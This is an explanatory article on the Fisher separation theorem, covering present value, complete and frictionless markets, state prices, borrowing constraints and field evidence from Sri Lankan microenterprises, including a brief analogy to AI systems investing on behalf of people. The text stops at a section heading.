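# The Fisher separation theorem and investing for people whose preferences are unknown

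## What the Fisher separation theorem says and who relies on it

The Fisher separation theorem is a result in financial economics about choosing investments, including for other people. If capital markets are complete and frictionless (both terms are defined below), the best investment for a firm does not depend on what its owners want to consume or when. The theorem is named after the American economist Irving Fisher, who set out the reasoning in 1907 and again in 1930. Much of modern corporate finance relies on it.

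The Fisher separation theorem describes a world in which one person can invest well for another without knowing what the other wants. A financial adviser normally begins by asking when the client will need the money, but in that world the adviser could skip the conversation and lose nothing. The owner is the person for whom someone makes an investment and who will consume or use the proceeds. The proxy is whoever chooses the investment, whether a manager, a trustee or an AI system. Separation is the property that the proxy can pick the best investment without knowing the owner's preferences.

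In *Understanding NPV*, a public lecture at Gresham College, Rau (2023) explains the idea with a story about a shipwreck. A captain and a passenger reach a desert island with a stock of potatoes, which they can eat now or plant for next season. Each extra potato they plant adds less to the harvest than the one before. The captain wants to eat now and the passenger would rather eat later, so if they farm together they cannot agree on how much to plant, and any compromise suits each of them less well than their own choice would. Then a banker arrives who will borrow or lend potatoes at 10 per cent, so that ten potatoes now can be exchanged for eleven next season. Now both castaways want to plant the same amount, because each does best if they keep planting for as long as one more potato in the ground yields more than 1.1 potatoes next season. The captain borrows against the harvest and eats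 early, while the passenger lends what she neither plants nor eats. Their tastes still differ, but now affect only how much each borrows or lends.

According to HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, the second half of the theorem is that a firm's choice of investment is also independent of how the firm pays for it. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and a machine costs $100. A firm that borrows the $100 owes $5 in interest after a year, while a firm that spends its own savings gives up the $5 it would have earned by lending them. Either way, the machine has to return at least 5 per cent to be worth buying. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved a related and better-known result, that under certain conditions a firm's mix of debt and shares does not affect what its capital costs.

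### The basic concepts

An interest rate is a price for time. At 5 per cent, $100 today exchanges for $105 a year from now. The present value of a future payment runs the same exchange backwards: it is what the payment is worth today at market prices. For a payment of X dollars due in t years at an annual interest rate r,

$$PV = \frac{X}{(1+r)^t}.$$

The University at Albany's *Rate-of-Return and Present Value* defines present value as "the dollars attainable now by borrowing against the future payment". By this definition, present value is the amount the owner can get today, regardless of anyone's opinion of how much the future matters. Net present value (NPV) is the present value of everything a project will pay minus the present value of everything it costs. A project that costs $100 now and pays $110 in a year has an NPV of about $4.76 at an interest rate of 5 per cent, since 110/1.05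 is roughly 104.76. The NPV rule is to accept projects whose NPV is above zero and, where projects exclude one another, to take the one with the highest NPV.

Time preference, or impatience, is how much more a person values a dollar today than a dollar next year. Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, treated impatience as something that changes with the income a person already has coming, which borrowing and lending alter. Suppose someone would at first give up $1.20 next year to have $1 now. If the market rate is 5 per cent, this person borrows, gaining money now and giving up money later, until one more dollar today is worth only $1.05 next year. A very patient person lends until the same is true. Once both have finished trading, each one's impatience at the margin, meaning for the next dollar, matches the market rate. A proxy who discounts an owner's future payments at the market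 rate is therefore using the owner's own rate, without having to ask for it.

Markets are complete when people can buy or sell, today, a payoff at any date and in any circumstance, such as a dollar in ten years or a dollar next year if the harvest fails. They are frictionless when there are no trading costs, no limits on borrowing and no gap between the rates at which people borrow and lend. *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets* (Smith, 1996) defines a frictionless market as one where an investor can trade any quantity of a security at the going price, including fractions of a share and negative amounts. (An investor holds a negative amount after selling something they don't own and still owe to somebody.) No real market is perfectly complete or frictionless.

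### From Fisher to Hirshleifer

Present value is much older than the theorem. *Great Moments in Financial Economics* (Rubinstein, 2015) lists the Dutch statesman Johan de Witt (writing in 1671), the mathematician Abraham de Moivre and the astronomer Edmund Halley among the early contributors to the idea. Rubinstein credits Fisher with the underlying theory, which connects the calculation to what a rational person would choose.

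That theory first appeared in *The Rate of Interest* (Fisher, 1907), which describes a landowner who can farm a plot, plant a forest on it or mine it. Farming brings a steady income, forestry a late one and mining an early one that runs out. Fisher advises the landowner to choose the use with the highest present value, then borrow or lend to have the income when they want it, so that "no one need be deterred from selecting an income because of its time-shape". Fisher's 1930 book repeats the example almost unchanged and separates the "two kinds of choice" more clearly. The choice of land use changes the present value of the owner's income, while borrowing and lending change only its timing, because every loan has the same present value as its repayment.

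Fisher called the assumption of free and riskless borrowing "a violent one". He gave the example of an owner whose entire wealth is young forest and who cannot borrow against the timber. Such an owner, whom Fisher called "land poor", has to starve or sell some of the land, and might sensibly choose a use with a lower present value. The choice would then depend on the owner's preferences about timing, which the theorem was supposed to make irrelevant. Fisher still thought that a business man of his day with access to loan markets could choose by present value to a very considerable extent.

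Fisher's landowner decides for himself, not through a proxy, and Fisher separates the two kinds of choice to help explain what sets the interest rate in an economy. The version that textbooks now teach owes a good deal to Jack Hirshleifer of the University of California, Los Angeles. HET Website describes his work as a "resurrection" of Fisher's theory, which began with *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision* (Hirshleifer, 1958). Hirshleifer considered a firm owned by one entrepreneur and split the decision into two stages. First, the firm picks the production plan with the highest present value. Then the entrepreneur borrows or lends to reach the preferred pattern of consumption. An entrepreneur who instead bends the firm's plan to fit personal tastes, for example by favouring projects that pay soon because he wants money soon, generally ends up with less than one who keeps the stages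 apart.

The name "Separation Theorem" came later, in Hirshleifer's 1970 textbook, *Investment, Interest, and Capital*. In a passage that Econlib (2019) reproduces, he wrote that "given perfect competition and complete markets", attained wealth alone should govern the productive decision, regardless of anyone's preferences about consumption. By then the theorem also covered risk, which Fisher had left out by assuming that everyone foresees every income exactly. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu had noted that the result still holds under uncertainty if markets are complete, and Hirshleifer developed the point in 1965, as did Jacques Drèze and Franco Modigliani in 1972. In the extended version, a project is worth whatever it would cost to buy a portfolio of securities with the same payoffs at every date and in every circumstance. Hirshleifer recognized that such a portfolio often doesn't exist.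 In a remark that Smith quotes from the same textbook, he wrote that "in the real world markets will necessarily be incomplete", because there are so many circumstances to cover and markets are costly to run.

### Who relies on it

Company managers rely on the theorem most, whether or not they have heard of it. A large company may have thousands of shareholders who buy and sell daily. Rau asks what a manager should do when choosing between a project that pays off in fifty years and one that pays off in two, if the shareholders are a mix of elderly pensioners and young business-school graduates. The manager can't follow the majority's preference without knowing who the majority are. If the theorem holds, the manager can ignore shareholders' preferences and maximise net present value. If the fifty-year project is worth more today, the pensioners can sell their shares at a price that reflects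 it and spend the money now.

The theorem supports both the NPV rule and the modern arrangement in which salaried managers run firms on behalf of strangers. If the theorem holds, according to the University of London's *Perspectives on Corporate Finance* (2023), managers "can be separate from owners without harming their interests". But although the theorem removes the need for managers to know what owners want, it doesn't make them honest or diligent. A manager may know which project is worth most and still choose another, to run a larger firm or have an easier job. Economists study that problem separately, under the name of agency theory.

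The NPV rule is widely used. The Association for Financial Professionals, a trade body, surveyed 295 corporate practitioners in October 2025 and found that 83 per cent of organisations evaluate projects by discounting their future cash flows (AFP, 2026). More than 80 per cent of respondents called NPV important to decisions, though they said the same of two rival measures, the internal rate of return and the return on investment. Some 38 per cent of organisations set their hurdle rate, the lowest return they will accept from a project, above their own estimate of their cost of capital, so they turn down some projects that the NPV rule would accept. In *Presidential Address*, a lecture to the American Finance Association, Graham (2022) concluded that real corporate decisions match textbook principles of this kind only in part. These findings don't count against the theorem as mathematics,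 but they do mean that the popularity of NPV is weak evidence that the theorem's conditions hold.

People also use the theorem to argue about what companies are for. An Econlib post pairs Hirshleifer's passage with an interview of the investor Kevin O'Leary, who imagines a chief executive giving $100 million of the company's money to a favourite charity. O'Leary argues that the company should instead pay its profits to shareholders and let them choose their own charities. This applies separation to giving, and it works if a dollar paid to a shareholder buys as much charity as a dollar the company gives directly. Matthias Görgens, a reader commenting below the post, pointed out that tax can break this equivalence. If the state taxes the dividend, the charity receives less, and even a small difference makes the owners' wishes relevant to the company's decision again.

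Similar reasoning appears in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Some proposals would have an AI gather resources for people now and let them decide later how to use them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) discusses whether humans with such help could match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. In a comment below the post, Paul Christiano said the instruction he had in mind was closer to "Make me money" than to an order to start a car company, and that a better one still would be "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI with that instruction is in roughly the same position as a manager whose shareholders are unknown. Whether it can do as well as the manager depends on whether influence behaves like money in a complete market, and there is no obvious reason to assume so.

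### What has to be true

Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a particular case has six conditions to check, whether the proxy is human or artificial.

1. The owner can borrow and lend at one interest rate, in any amount. Fisher's land-poor forester fails here.
2. The market prices the project's risks. For each way the project could turn out, there are traded securities that show what a dollar in that event is worth today. Otherwise the value of the project depends partly on how the owner feels about bearing the risk.
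3. The owner can buy and sell whatever the project uses up or produces. An investment that consumes the owner's evenings, or a view the owner loves, has a cost that no market price reveals.
4. The owner and the firm are price-takers, meaning that their own trades and output are too small to change market prices. Fisher assumed this outright: each person in his market is so insignificant that the interest rate is simply a given.
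5. If there are several owners, they agree on what the proxy should maximise. With complete, frictionless markets and price-taking, agreement comes free, since the plan with the highest present value gives every owner the most to spend. When one of those conditions fails, two owners of the same firm can want different projects, and a proxy who knows both of their minds perfectly may still have no right answer.
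6. Later trade can serve the owner's wants. A proxy may be ignorant of those wants, but the owner has to discover them while it is still possible to exchange the proceeds for the things wanted.

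## How to choose an investment when everything can be bought and sold

If all six conditions hold, the proxy first lists the feasible plans and what each would cost and pay at every date. The proxy then calculates each plan's present value at market prices and carries out the plan with the highest. Finally, the owner borrows or lends until the timing of the income suits them.

Fisher put numbers on the landowner's choice between farming, forestry and mining. Farming brings in $450 a year for ever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, then $500 a year for ever. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until the ore runs out. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, farming is worth $9,000 today, forestry $8,820 and mining $9,110.

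The landowner should therefore mine, even if they want a steady income to live on. They can lend $1,544.50 of the first year's $2,000 and smaller sums in the years that follow. By the time the mine closes, they have $9,110 on loan, which earns $455.50 a year for ever. This income has the same timing as the income from farming and is $5.50 a year higher. An owner who prefers the late income of forestry can copy that timing too, and will receive about 3 per cent more each year than the trees would have paid.

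The proxy needs to know what each plan would pay and what the market charges for money at each date. Smith calls this information objective, because it is the same whoever owns the project. A proxy who gets it wrong, for example by overestimating the ore, will still choose badly for every owner.

### Why the same plan is best for every owner

The proof has two steps and needs no calculus. Take an owner who cares about consumption now, c₀, and consumption next year, c₁. Let W be the owner's wealth, meaning the present value of the chosen plan plus that of anything else they own. By borrowing or lending at the interest rate r, the owner can reach any combination that satisfies

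$$c_0 + \frac{c_1}{1+r} \le W.$$

The plan affects this budget only through W, so two plans with the same present value give the owner the same options, even if their timing is opposite. The owner's preferences determine only which of the affordable combinations they pick.

The second step compares a larger budget with a smaller one. Suppose one plan gives the owner a wealth of 164 and another gives 155. With the richer plan, the owner can afford whatever they would have picked under the poorer one and have at least 9 left over. Anyone who has a use for more money is therefore better off with the richer plan. The same comparison works for any two plans, so the plan with the highest present value is best for every owner.

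This argument holds whether the owner is patient or impatient, selfish or generous, and their tastes need not fit any formula. But it does require them to choose sensibly from what they can afford. It doesn't cover someone who would gamble away any cash within reach, and who might be better off with a slow-growing forest.

Fisher gave a geometric version of the argument. On a graph with money now on one axis and money next year on the other, all combinations with the same present value lie on a straight line, and lines farther from the origin have greater present values. The best plan is the point on the curve of feasible plans that reaches the farthest line. Fisher added that the argument extends by analogy to any number of dates.

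Reid and Musser (1984), in *Some Theoretical and Methodological Issues in Analyzing Investment Decisions of Farmers*, reached the same result with calculus. They first maximised an owner's utility, a numerical measure of how much the owner likes each combination of consumption now and later. They found that the owner should keep investing until one more dollar returns exactly 1 + r next year. They then dropped the utility function, maximised wealth alone and got the same condition. Parks and Zivot, in lecture slides on the theorem, describe wealth maximisation as necessary for utility maximisation. It isn't sufficient, because the owner can still spend the wealth badly.

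### A worked example with three owners

An owner has 100 now, and the interest rate is 25 per cent. Investing an amount I yields 20√I next year, so returns diminish: investing 25 yields 100, but investing four times as much yields only twice as much. The owner's wealth is whatever they don't invest plus the present value of the output:

$$W = 100 - I + \frac{20\sqrt{I}}{1.25} = 100 - I + 16\sqrt{I} = 164 - (\sqrt{I} - 8)^2.$$

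The squared term can only reduce wealth, so wealth is highest when that term is zero, which happens when √I is 8 and I is 64. Output is then 160, which is worth 128 today. Adding the 36 that the owner didn't invest gives a wealth of 164. Investing 49 or 81 would give 163.

Investing 64 makes the owner wealthiest, even though smaller investments earn a higher percentage return. Investing 25 quadruples the owner's money, while investing 64 multiplies it by only 2.5. But stopping at 25 leaves the owner less wealthy, at 155, because each of the next 39 units would have earned more than the 25 per cent interest on a loan. At 64, the return on one more unit has fallen to exactly 25 per cent.

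Three owners in this position each have utility ln c₀ + β ln c₁, where β is the weight the owner puts on next year. It is 4 for a patient owner, 1 for a neutral one and 0.25 for an impatient one. Each owner therefore spends the fraction 1/(1 + β) of their wealth now and leaves the rest for next year.

| Owner | Invests | Consumes now | Borrows or lends | Consumes next year | Would invest with no market |
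|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 4) | 64 | 32.8 | lends 3.2 | 164 | 66.7 |
| Neutral (β = 1) | 64 | 82 | borrows 46 | 102.5 | 33.3 |
| Impatient (β = 0.25) | 64 | 131.2 | borrows 95.2 | 41 | 11.1 |

All three invest 64, although the impatient owner consumes four times as much now as the patient one. The last column shows what happens if nobody can borrow or lend. Each owner can consume now only what they don't invest, and next year only what the investment yields. The best investment is then 100β/(2 + β), which depends on the owner's tastes.

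The market helps the impatient owner most. With it, they could consume 93.9 next year instead of 66.7, while consuming the same 88.9 now. The patient owner gains almost nothing, because the 66.7 they invest without the market is already close to the best investment.

With the market, a proxy who doesn't know which of the three owners they work for can invest 64 and be right. Without a market, the same investment leaves the impatient owner with 36 to consume now and 160 next year. By that owner's own utility function, this is as bad as taking the plan they would have chosen for themselves and cutting consumption by 42 per cent in both years.

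The impatient owner also depends heavily on the lender, who must lend 95.2 today against a future harvest. *Valuation*, an online text from Stanford University, points out that outsiders often cannot confirm what a project will produce, and that banks spend a lot finding out. If lenders covered that cost by charging borrowers more than they pay savers, the three owners might no longer agree on 64.

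### Adding risk

So far every plan has paid a known amount. Fisher later allowed plans to differ in risk too, but economists had not yet worked out how to price each possible outcome separately. In *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, first presented in 1952, Arrow (1964) imagined a security that pays one unit of money only if a particular circumstance occurs. Any other security is equivalent to a bundle of these. For example, a share that pays 2 in a boom and 1 in a slump is the same as two boom securities and one slump security. Today's price of one of these elementary securities is called a state price.

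Suppose next year will bring either a boom or a slump. One unit of money in a boom costs 0.5 today, and one unit in a slump costs 0.3. A repair shop costs 50 to set up and will pay 60 in a boom and 90 in a slump, when people mend things they would otherwise replace. Its present value is

$$0.5 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 90 = 57.$$

Buying the same payoffs without running a repair shop would cost 57, so the shop has an NPV of 7 and is worth setting up. The owner can take the gain as 7 today, as 14 if there is a boom, as 23.3 if there is a slump, or as a mix of these.

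State prices account for time as well as risk. Buying one boom security and one slump security guarantees one unit next year and costs 0.8 today. That is a return of 25 per cent, the interest rate in the earlier example. The earlier example is therefore a special case, in which the project pays the same amount whatever happens.

People don't have to trade these elementary securities directly, since the proxy can work out their prices from those of ordinary securities. Suppose a bond that pays 1 in either case costs 0.8, and the share that pays 2 in a boom and 1 in a slump costs 1.3. Buying the share and selling the bond leaves a payoff of 1 in a boom and nothing in a slump, at a cost of 0.5. Subtracting this from the bond's price gives 0.3 as the price of a payoff of 1 in a slump. To copy the repair shop, an investor would buy 120 bonds and sell 30 borrowed shares, which again costs 57. *Valuation*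 gives a general method that uses matrix algebra and works when there are as many securities as circumstances, provided no security duplicates a mix of the others. The method fails when no traded security distinguishes one circumstance from another, because their separate prices can't be worked out.

This calculation doesn't need probabilities, because the prices already reflect both the odds and how people feel about risk. A proxy who thinks a boom almost certain and one who doubts it will both value the repair shop at 57, as long as they agree that it would pay 60 in a boom and 90 in a slump. If everyone puts the chance of a boom at 70 per cent, the shop's average payoff is 69, and discounting that at 25 per cent gives only 55.2. The market value is higher because the shop pays most in a slump, when money is scarcer. A slump unit costs 0.3 for a 30 per cent chance of payment, while a boom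 unit costs only 0.5 for a 70 per cent chance.

The two-step proof still works. The owner's budget now covers consumption today, in a boom and in a slump, each at its own price, and the project again affects that budget only through the owner's wealth. The owner can move money between any two circumstances by first exchanging it for money today. At the prices above, an owner could sell 5 units of slump money for 1.5 today and use that to buy 3 units of boom money. *Time-state Claims*, a companion text to *Valuation*, shows that a full set of state prices is enough for any trade a person might want. Reid and Musser repeated their derivation with two circumstances and again found that maximising wealth and maximising utility led to the same investment. The proxy therefore doesn't need to know how much risk the owner can tolerate.

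Arrow's paper dealt only with exchange, though he remarked that adding production would not be difficult. He studied how people can best share risk, and showed that securities payable in money make this possible with relatively few markets. With 1,000 goods and 100 possible circumstances, separate contracts for every good in every circumstance would require 100,000 markets. Arrow's scheme requires 1,100, with 100 for the securities and 1,000 ordinary markets for goods.

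Magill and Quinzii (2023) explain in *Incomplete Markets* that this saving depends on people correctly anticipating what every good will cost in every circumstance. Otherwise, an owner who sets aside 60 for a boom may find that it buys less than planned. The proxy also has to anticipate some prices, because the repair shop's 60 depends on the price of repairs in a boom.

The proof also assumes that the owner collects the whole value of the plan. *Valuation* describes a firm whose only asset is an apple tree, which will bear 63 apples in good weather and 48 in bad. The firm has promised its bondholders 60 apples, or its whole crop if that is smaller. At the text's state prices (0.285 for an apple in good weather and 0.665 for one in bad), the tree is worth 49.875 apples today. The manager can swap it for a tree that bears 61 or 49, which is worth 49.970. But the swap would reduce the value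 of the shares from 0.855 to 0.285, because the extra apple in bad weather would go to the bondholders, while the two lost in good weather would have gone to the shareholders. Someone who owned all the bonds and shares would want the swap, but someone who owned only shares would oppose it. The bondholders and shareholders could negotiate a deal that suits both, though the legal costs might exceed the gain.

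### What the owner still has to decide

The theorem covers only the choice of investments. The owner's preferences still determine how much the owner saves and which risks the owner ends up bearing.

An owner's saving is the part of their present resources they don't consume. In the worked example, the patient owner saves 67.2 out of 100 and the neutral owner saves 18. The impatient owner consumes 31.2 more than they started with, so their saving is negative. All three still invest 64, and they borrow or lend the difference between that and their saving. A trustee who only chooses investments can therefore ignore β. If the trustee also sets the beneficiary's yearly allowance, they need to know β or leave the beneficiary free to borrow and lend.

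Risk works the same way. Suppose three people each own a repair shop that pays 60 in a boom and 90 in a slump. The first is a builder who loses work in slumps and keeps the payoffs as they are. The second wants the same income whatever happens, so trades some of the slump payoff for a larger boom payoff and gets 71.25 either way. The third is a bankruptcy lawyer whose practice does well in slumps, and who trades for 90 in a boom and 40 in a slump. Each of these combinations costs 57 at market prices. All three were right to set up the shop, but a proxy could not have guessed which combination each would want.

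The NPV rule doesn't help choose between shares and bonds. *Valuation* points out that a security that sells at its market value has an NPV of zero, so every portfolio of such securities also has an NPV of zero. This does no harm in a frictionless market, because an owner who dislikes the proxy's portfolio can exchange it for another of equal value. But an owner who can't or won't trade is left with the timing and risks the proxy chose.

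### How prices replace knowledge of preferences

Without a market, the proxy would have to ask each owner how much they would need next year in return for giving up one unit now. If the three owners in the worked example had each invested 64 and could not trade, each would have 36 to consume now and 160 next year. The patient owner would then need 1.1 units next year, the neutral owner 4.4 and the impatient owner 17.8. Once they can borrow and lend, all three need 1.25 units, which the proxy can calculate from the interest rate.

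Preferences still affect investment because they help set the interest rate. Suppose the three owners represent three equal groups, each so large that no single member can move the rate, and the groups trade only with one another. At 25 per cent, they would want to borrow far more than they would lend. Lending matches borrowing only when the rate rises to about 73 per cent, and at that rate everyone invests 33.3. If the impatient group becomes as patient as the patient one, the rate settles at about 36 per cent and everyone invests 53.8, including the neutral group, whose preferences haven't changed. A proxy for someone in the neutral group would make the right adjustment by watching the rate, without knowing why it fell.

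As HET Website explains, the interest rate that balances the supply of and demand for loans also makes total saving equal total investment, even though individual owners may save much more or much less than they invest. Small changes in that rate can change which plan is best. At 5 per cent, Fisher's landowner should mine. At 4.5 per cent, he should farm, because farming is worth $10,000, compared with $9,920 for forestry and $9,280 for mining. At 4 per cent, forestry is best, at $11,300. When people become more patient and the rate falls, a proxy who follows present value will switch to plans that pay later.

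Fisher noted that this doesn't work for a society as a whole, which can't change the timing of its income by borrowing because "there is no one outside to trade with". It can change the timing only by changing what it produces. A proxy who chose investments for everyone at once would therefore need to know when the owners wanted to consume, because the owners would have no outside market in which to correct the timing afterwards.

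## Can the owner borrow and lend at one rate?

Few people can borrow at the rate they earn on their savings. According to the online textbook CORE Econ, this is because no enforceable contract can guarantee repayment. Lenders often protect themselves by asking borrowers to put some of their own money into a project. People with little wealth can't do that, so lenders often turn them down or charge them higher interest.

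### Lenders, borrowers and those in between

Hirshleifer showed in 1958 that when borrowing costs more than lending earns, the right discount rate depends on whether the owner lends, borrows or does neither. Juster and Shay restated his analysis in *A Geometrical Model for the Analysis of Consumer Investment Decisions* (1964). An owner who ends up lending should invest until the last unit returns only the lending rate, because beyond that point lending pays better. An owner who ends up borrowing should stop sooner, when the return has fallen to the borrowing rate, because investing more would earn less than the loan costs. An owner who does neither, finding loans too expensive and the return on savings too low, should invest until the return on the last unit matches their own impatience, at some rate between the other two.

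In the last section's example, each owner has 100 now, and investing I yields 20√I next year. The last unit invested therefore returns 10/√I. Suppose that lending still earns 25 per cent but loans now cost 100 per cent. A lender still invests 64, but a borrower stops once 10/√I has fallen to 2, which happens at 25. The amounts invested by the three owners are now different:

| Owner | One rate of 25% | Lends at 25%, borrows at 100% | Lends at 25%, cannot borrow |
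|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (β = 4) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Neutral (β = 1) | 64 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Impatient (β = 0.25) | 64 | 25 | 11.1 |

The patient owner would lend anyway, so the borrowing rate doesn't affect them. The neutral owner stops investing at 33.3, where one more unit would return 73 per cent. That is too little to justify a loan at 100 per cent, but far more than lending would earn. No bank quotes this 73 per cent rate, so a proxy could calculate it only by first working out what the owner wants to consume, and would then no longer need a discount rate.

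Averaging the two rates doesn't help. At 62.5 per cent, the best investment would be 37.9, which is wrong for all three.

If the proxy invests 64 for the impatient owner, the owner can still borrow against the harvest at 100 per cent, but consumes 7.2 per cent less in both years than if the proxy had invested 25. If the proxy invests 25 for the patient owner, that owner consumes 5.5 per cent less than if the proxy had invested 64. A proxy who can't tell the owners apart could invest 41, and none of the three would lose more than about 1.6 per cent of their consumption. Although separation fails, a proxy who knows both rates can keep the loss small in this example, because even an expensive loan lets the owner undo part of the mistake.

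### When the owner can't borrow enough

With no loans at all, the same compromise of 41 is as bad for the impatient owner as an 18 per cent cut in consumption in both years. A borrowing limit has this effect only on owners who reach it. Juster and Shay considered a consumer who can borrow at a fixed rate up to a maximum. If the consumer wants less than the maximum, the borrowing rate is still the right discount rate. If they want more, their own impatience determines the right rate, which may be well above anything a lender charges.

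The problem is worse when the investment is all or nothing, like a car. Suppose someone has an income of 100 this year and 100 next year, can't borrow, and weights the two years equally, as the neutral owner does. They can spend 40 now on a machine that will bring in 80 next year. If they buy it, they consume 60 and then 180, which they prefer to 100 and 100. But after buying it, they would want 3 units next year for giving up one more unit now. Discounted at that rate, the 80 is worth 26.7, less than the 40 spent, so the NPV rule would reject a machine the owner is right to buy. Juster and Shay found no formally correct discount rate for such cases.

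They also pointed out that savings have a value beyond the interest they earn, because they protect the owner in an emergency. Withdrawing the first dollar may cost the owner only the lost interest, but the last few dollars are worth much more. So a proxy can't assume that the owner would part with all of the savings at the bank's rate.

### Attempts to save the present-value rule

Hirshleifer thought economists were wrong to seek a formula for these markets that would identify the best investments "independently of consumption decisions". Puu and Ruiz, who quote him in *Investment decisions reconsidered* (2008), agreed that no single discount rate will work, but showed that one plan can still be best for everyone.

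In their method, the proxy values each plan at every possible sequence of borrowing and lending rates, because an owner might save in the first year and borrow in the second, or do the reverse. If one plan is worth the most under every sequence, every owner should choose it, whatever their other income and however impatient they are. If the ranking changes from one sequence to another, the choice depends on the owner. Comparing plans with payments on three dates takes four calculations, and comparing plans with payments on eleven dates takes 1,024.

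The proof relies on the fact that a customer earns the low rate on savings and pays the high rate on debts. With any other assignment of the two rates, the customer's balance would be at least as large, because savings would earn more or debts would cost less. So if a series of deposits and withdrawals leaves the account free of debt at the rates the customer actually faces, it also does so at every other sequence of the two rates. Puu and Ruiz used this to describe everything an owner can do at the bank as a list of present-value conditions, one for each sequence.

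They illustrated the result with a project that returns 50 per cent in a year. If savings earn nothing and loans cost 25 per cent, everyone should take it. If savings earn 75 per cent and loans cost 100 per cent, nobody should. If savings earn 40 per cent and loans cost 60 per cent, the right choice depends on the owner. At those rates, a project that costs 100 has an NPV of 7.1 when discounted at the savings rate and minus 6.3 when discounted at the loan rate.

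This recovers separation for some but not all choices between plans. It also assumes that the owner foresees all payments and interest rates, and can borrow any amount at the loan rate. *Present value criterion* (Liu, Rettenmaier and Saving, 2004) likewise extends the rule to markets with unequal rates. It offers a more general criterion and uses it to explain features of the ordinary one.

Cantor and Lippman (1983), in *Investment Selection with Imperfect Capital Markets*, instead imposed a borrowing limit and favoured the internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which a project's NPV would be zero. They related it to how fast money can grow inside the project over the long run. Suppose one project turns 100 into 150 in a year and another turns 100 into 220 in two years. At a market rate of 10 per cent, a single run of the second has the higher NPV. But an owner who can't borrow,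 and who keeps reinvesting all the proceeds in the same kind of project, will have 5,767 after ten years with the first and 5,154 with the second. The first also has the higher internal rate of return, at 50 per cent against 48. The internal rate of return is useful to an owner who wants to build up money over many years, but a proxy for an unknown owner doesn't know whether the owner is willing to wait that long.

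### A test for the proxy

These results imply that a plan is safe for every owner if it has a higher present value than the alternative at both the lending and the borrowing rate, and if it doesn't rely on loans the owner can't get. To apply this test, the proxy subtracts the alternative's payments from the plan's at each date.

Often the difference changes sign only once. If the plan gives up money early to gain more later, the hardest owner to satisfy is one who has to borrow to cover the early shortfall. If the later gains repay that loan with something left over, the plan is better for everyone who can get the loan. In the first of Puu and Ruiz's cases, the owner borrows 100 at 25 per cent, repays 125 out of the 150 and keeps 25. Someone who can't borrow the 100 and has no savings to spare might reasonably refuse.

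If the plan brings money in earlier than the alternative, the owner doesn't need a loan. They can lend the early gain and use the proceeds to cover the later shortfall, so the plan only has to be worth more at the lending rate. Fisher's mine is worth more at a lending rate of 5 per cent, so it is the best choice even for a landowner who can't get a loan. But if savings earn 4.5 per cent and loans cost 5 per cent, farming is worth more at the lending rate and mining at the borrowing rate, so the best use of the land depends on the landowner.

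When the difference between two plans' payments changes sign more than once, a plan can be worth more at both the lending rate and the borrowing rate and still leave an owner worse off. Suppose that one plan pays 10 more than another now, 25 less next year and 20 more the year after. With lending at 25 per cent and borrowing at 100 per cent, this difference is worth 2.8 today at the lending rate and 2.5 at the borrowing rate. But suppose the owner is saving this year and will have to borrow next year. The extra 10 grows to 12.5, which covers half of next year's shortfall. The owner borrows the other 12.5, owes 25 a year later and receives only 20. Puu and Ruiz therefore also check sequences that mix the two rates.

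In the 20√I example, no plan passes the test, because investing 64 is best at the lending rate and investing 25 is best at the borrowing rate. The test still narrows the choice, because as long as owners can borrow at 100 per cent, they should all invest between 25 and 64.

### Selling instead of borrowing

An owner who wants cash early may be able to sell the investment instead of borrowing against it. If the impatient owner could sell next year's harvest to someone who would accept a 25 per cent return, investing 64 would again be best for all three owners, regardless of what banks charged for loans.

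Shareholders in a listed company are in roughly this position. Van Hulle, in *Net Present Value Maximization and Imperfections in the Loan Market*, argued that shareholders can still agree on the NPV rule when loan rates are unequal, provided that investors are sufficiently competitive. Senbet and Taggart (1981), in *Capital Structure Equilibrium Under Incomplete Market Conditions*, distinguished between shareholders who can sell when a firm changes its policy and those who have to keep their shares. Shareholders who can sell want whatever raises the share price. Among those who can't, private borrowers want the firm to borrow for them, and private lenders want it to lend.

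Firms can often borrow more cheaply than their owners, partly because one large borrower is easier to monitor than many small ones. Senbet and Taggart showed that if firms have this advantage, they will take over the borrowing and lending, and the gap between owners' discount rates will shrink to the smaller gap that firms face. A manager of a large company can therefore rely on the NPV rule even if many shareholders pay high rates on their credit cards. But the owner of a corner shop has no shares to sell, and a buyer would find it as hard as a bank does to check what the shop will earn.

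### Evidence from small businesses in Sri Lanka

If a borrowing limit holds an owner back, extra money should earn more in the owner's business than a loan would cost. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008) tested this in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* by giving money to small businesses in southern Sri Lanka. Their main sample was 408 businesses without paid employees, such as grocery stores, bicycle repairers and makers of lace or bamboo goods. Each had less than about $1,000 of capital, not counting land and buildings, and the median was about $180. The researchers randomly chose some of the businesses to receive $100 or $200, either in cash or as equipment and stock the owner chose. They surveyed the businesses every quarter from 2005 to 2007.

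Random grants solve two problems with earlier estimates. Able owners may have both more capital and higher profits, so comparing large and small shops can be misleading. And people who apply for loans may have unusually good uses for the money. In this experiment, owners received grants at random, whether or not they would have sought a loan.

On average, a $100 grant raised monthly profits by about $5.40, compared with typical profits of $30. Some owners worked longer hours after receiving a grant. After deducting a value for the extra work, de Mel and colleagues estimated the return on the added capital at 4.6 to 5.3 per cent a month, or 55 to 63 per cent a year without compounding. Banks and microfinance lenders charged 12 to 20 per cent a year after inflation. Businesses without grants dropped out of the survey more often, which could have distorted the comparison. Even under the least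 favourable assumption, the return was 2.6 per cent a month, or about 31 per cent a year.

De Mel and colleagues also cite high returns in Mexico and India. A similar but smaller experiment in Mexico found returns of 250 to 360 per cent a year. In India, Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo used a change in the rules on which firms could receive earmarked bank loans to estimate returns of 74 to 100 per cent, though only for firms that applied for credit.

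A proxy who invested for a Sri Lankan shopkeeper and used the bank's 20 per cent as the discount rate could therefore do harm. An outside investment that returned 30 per cent a year would look attractive, but the same money might have earned 60 per cent in the shop.

### Why the owners didn't borrow

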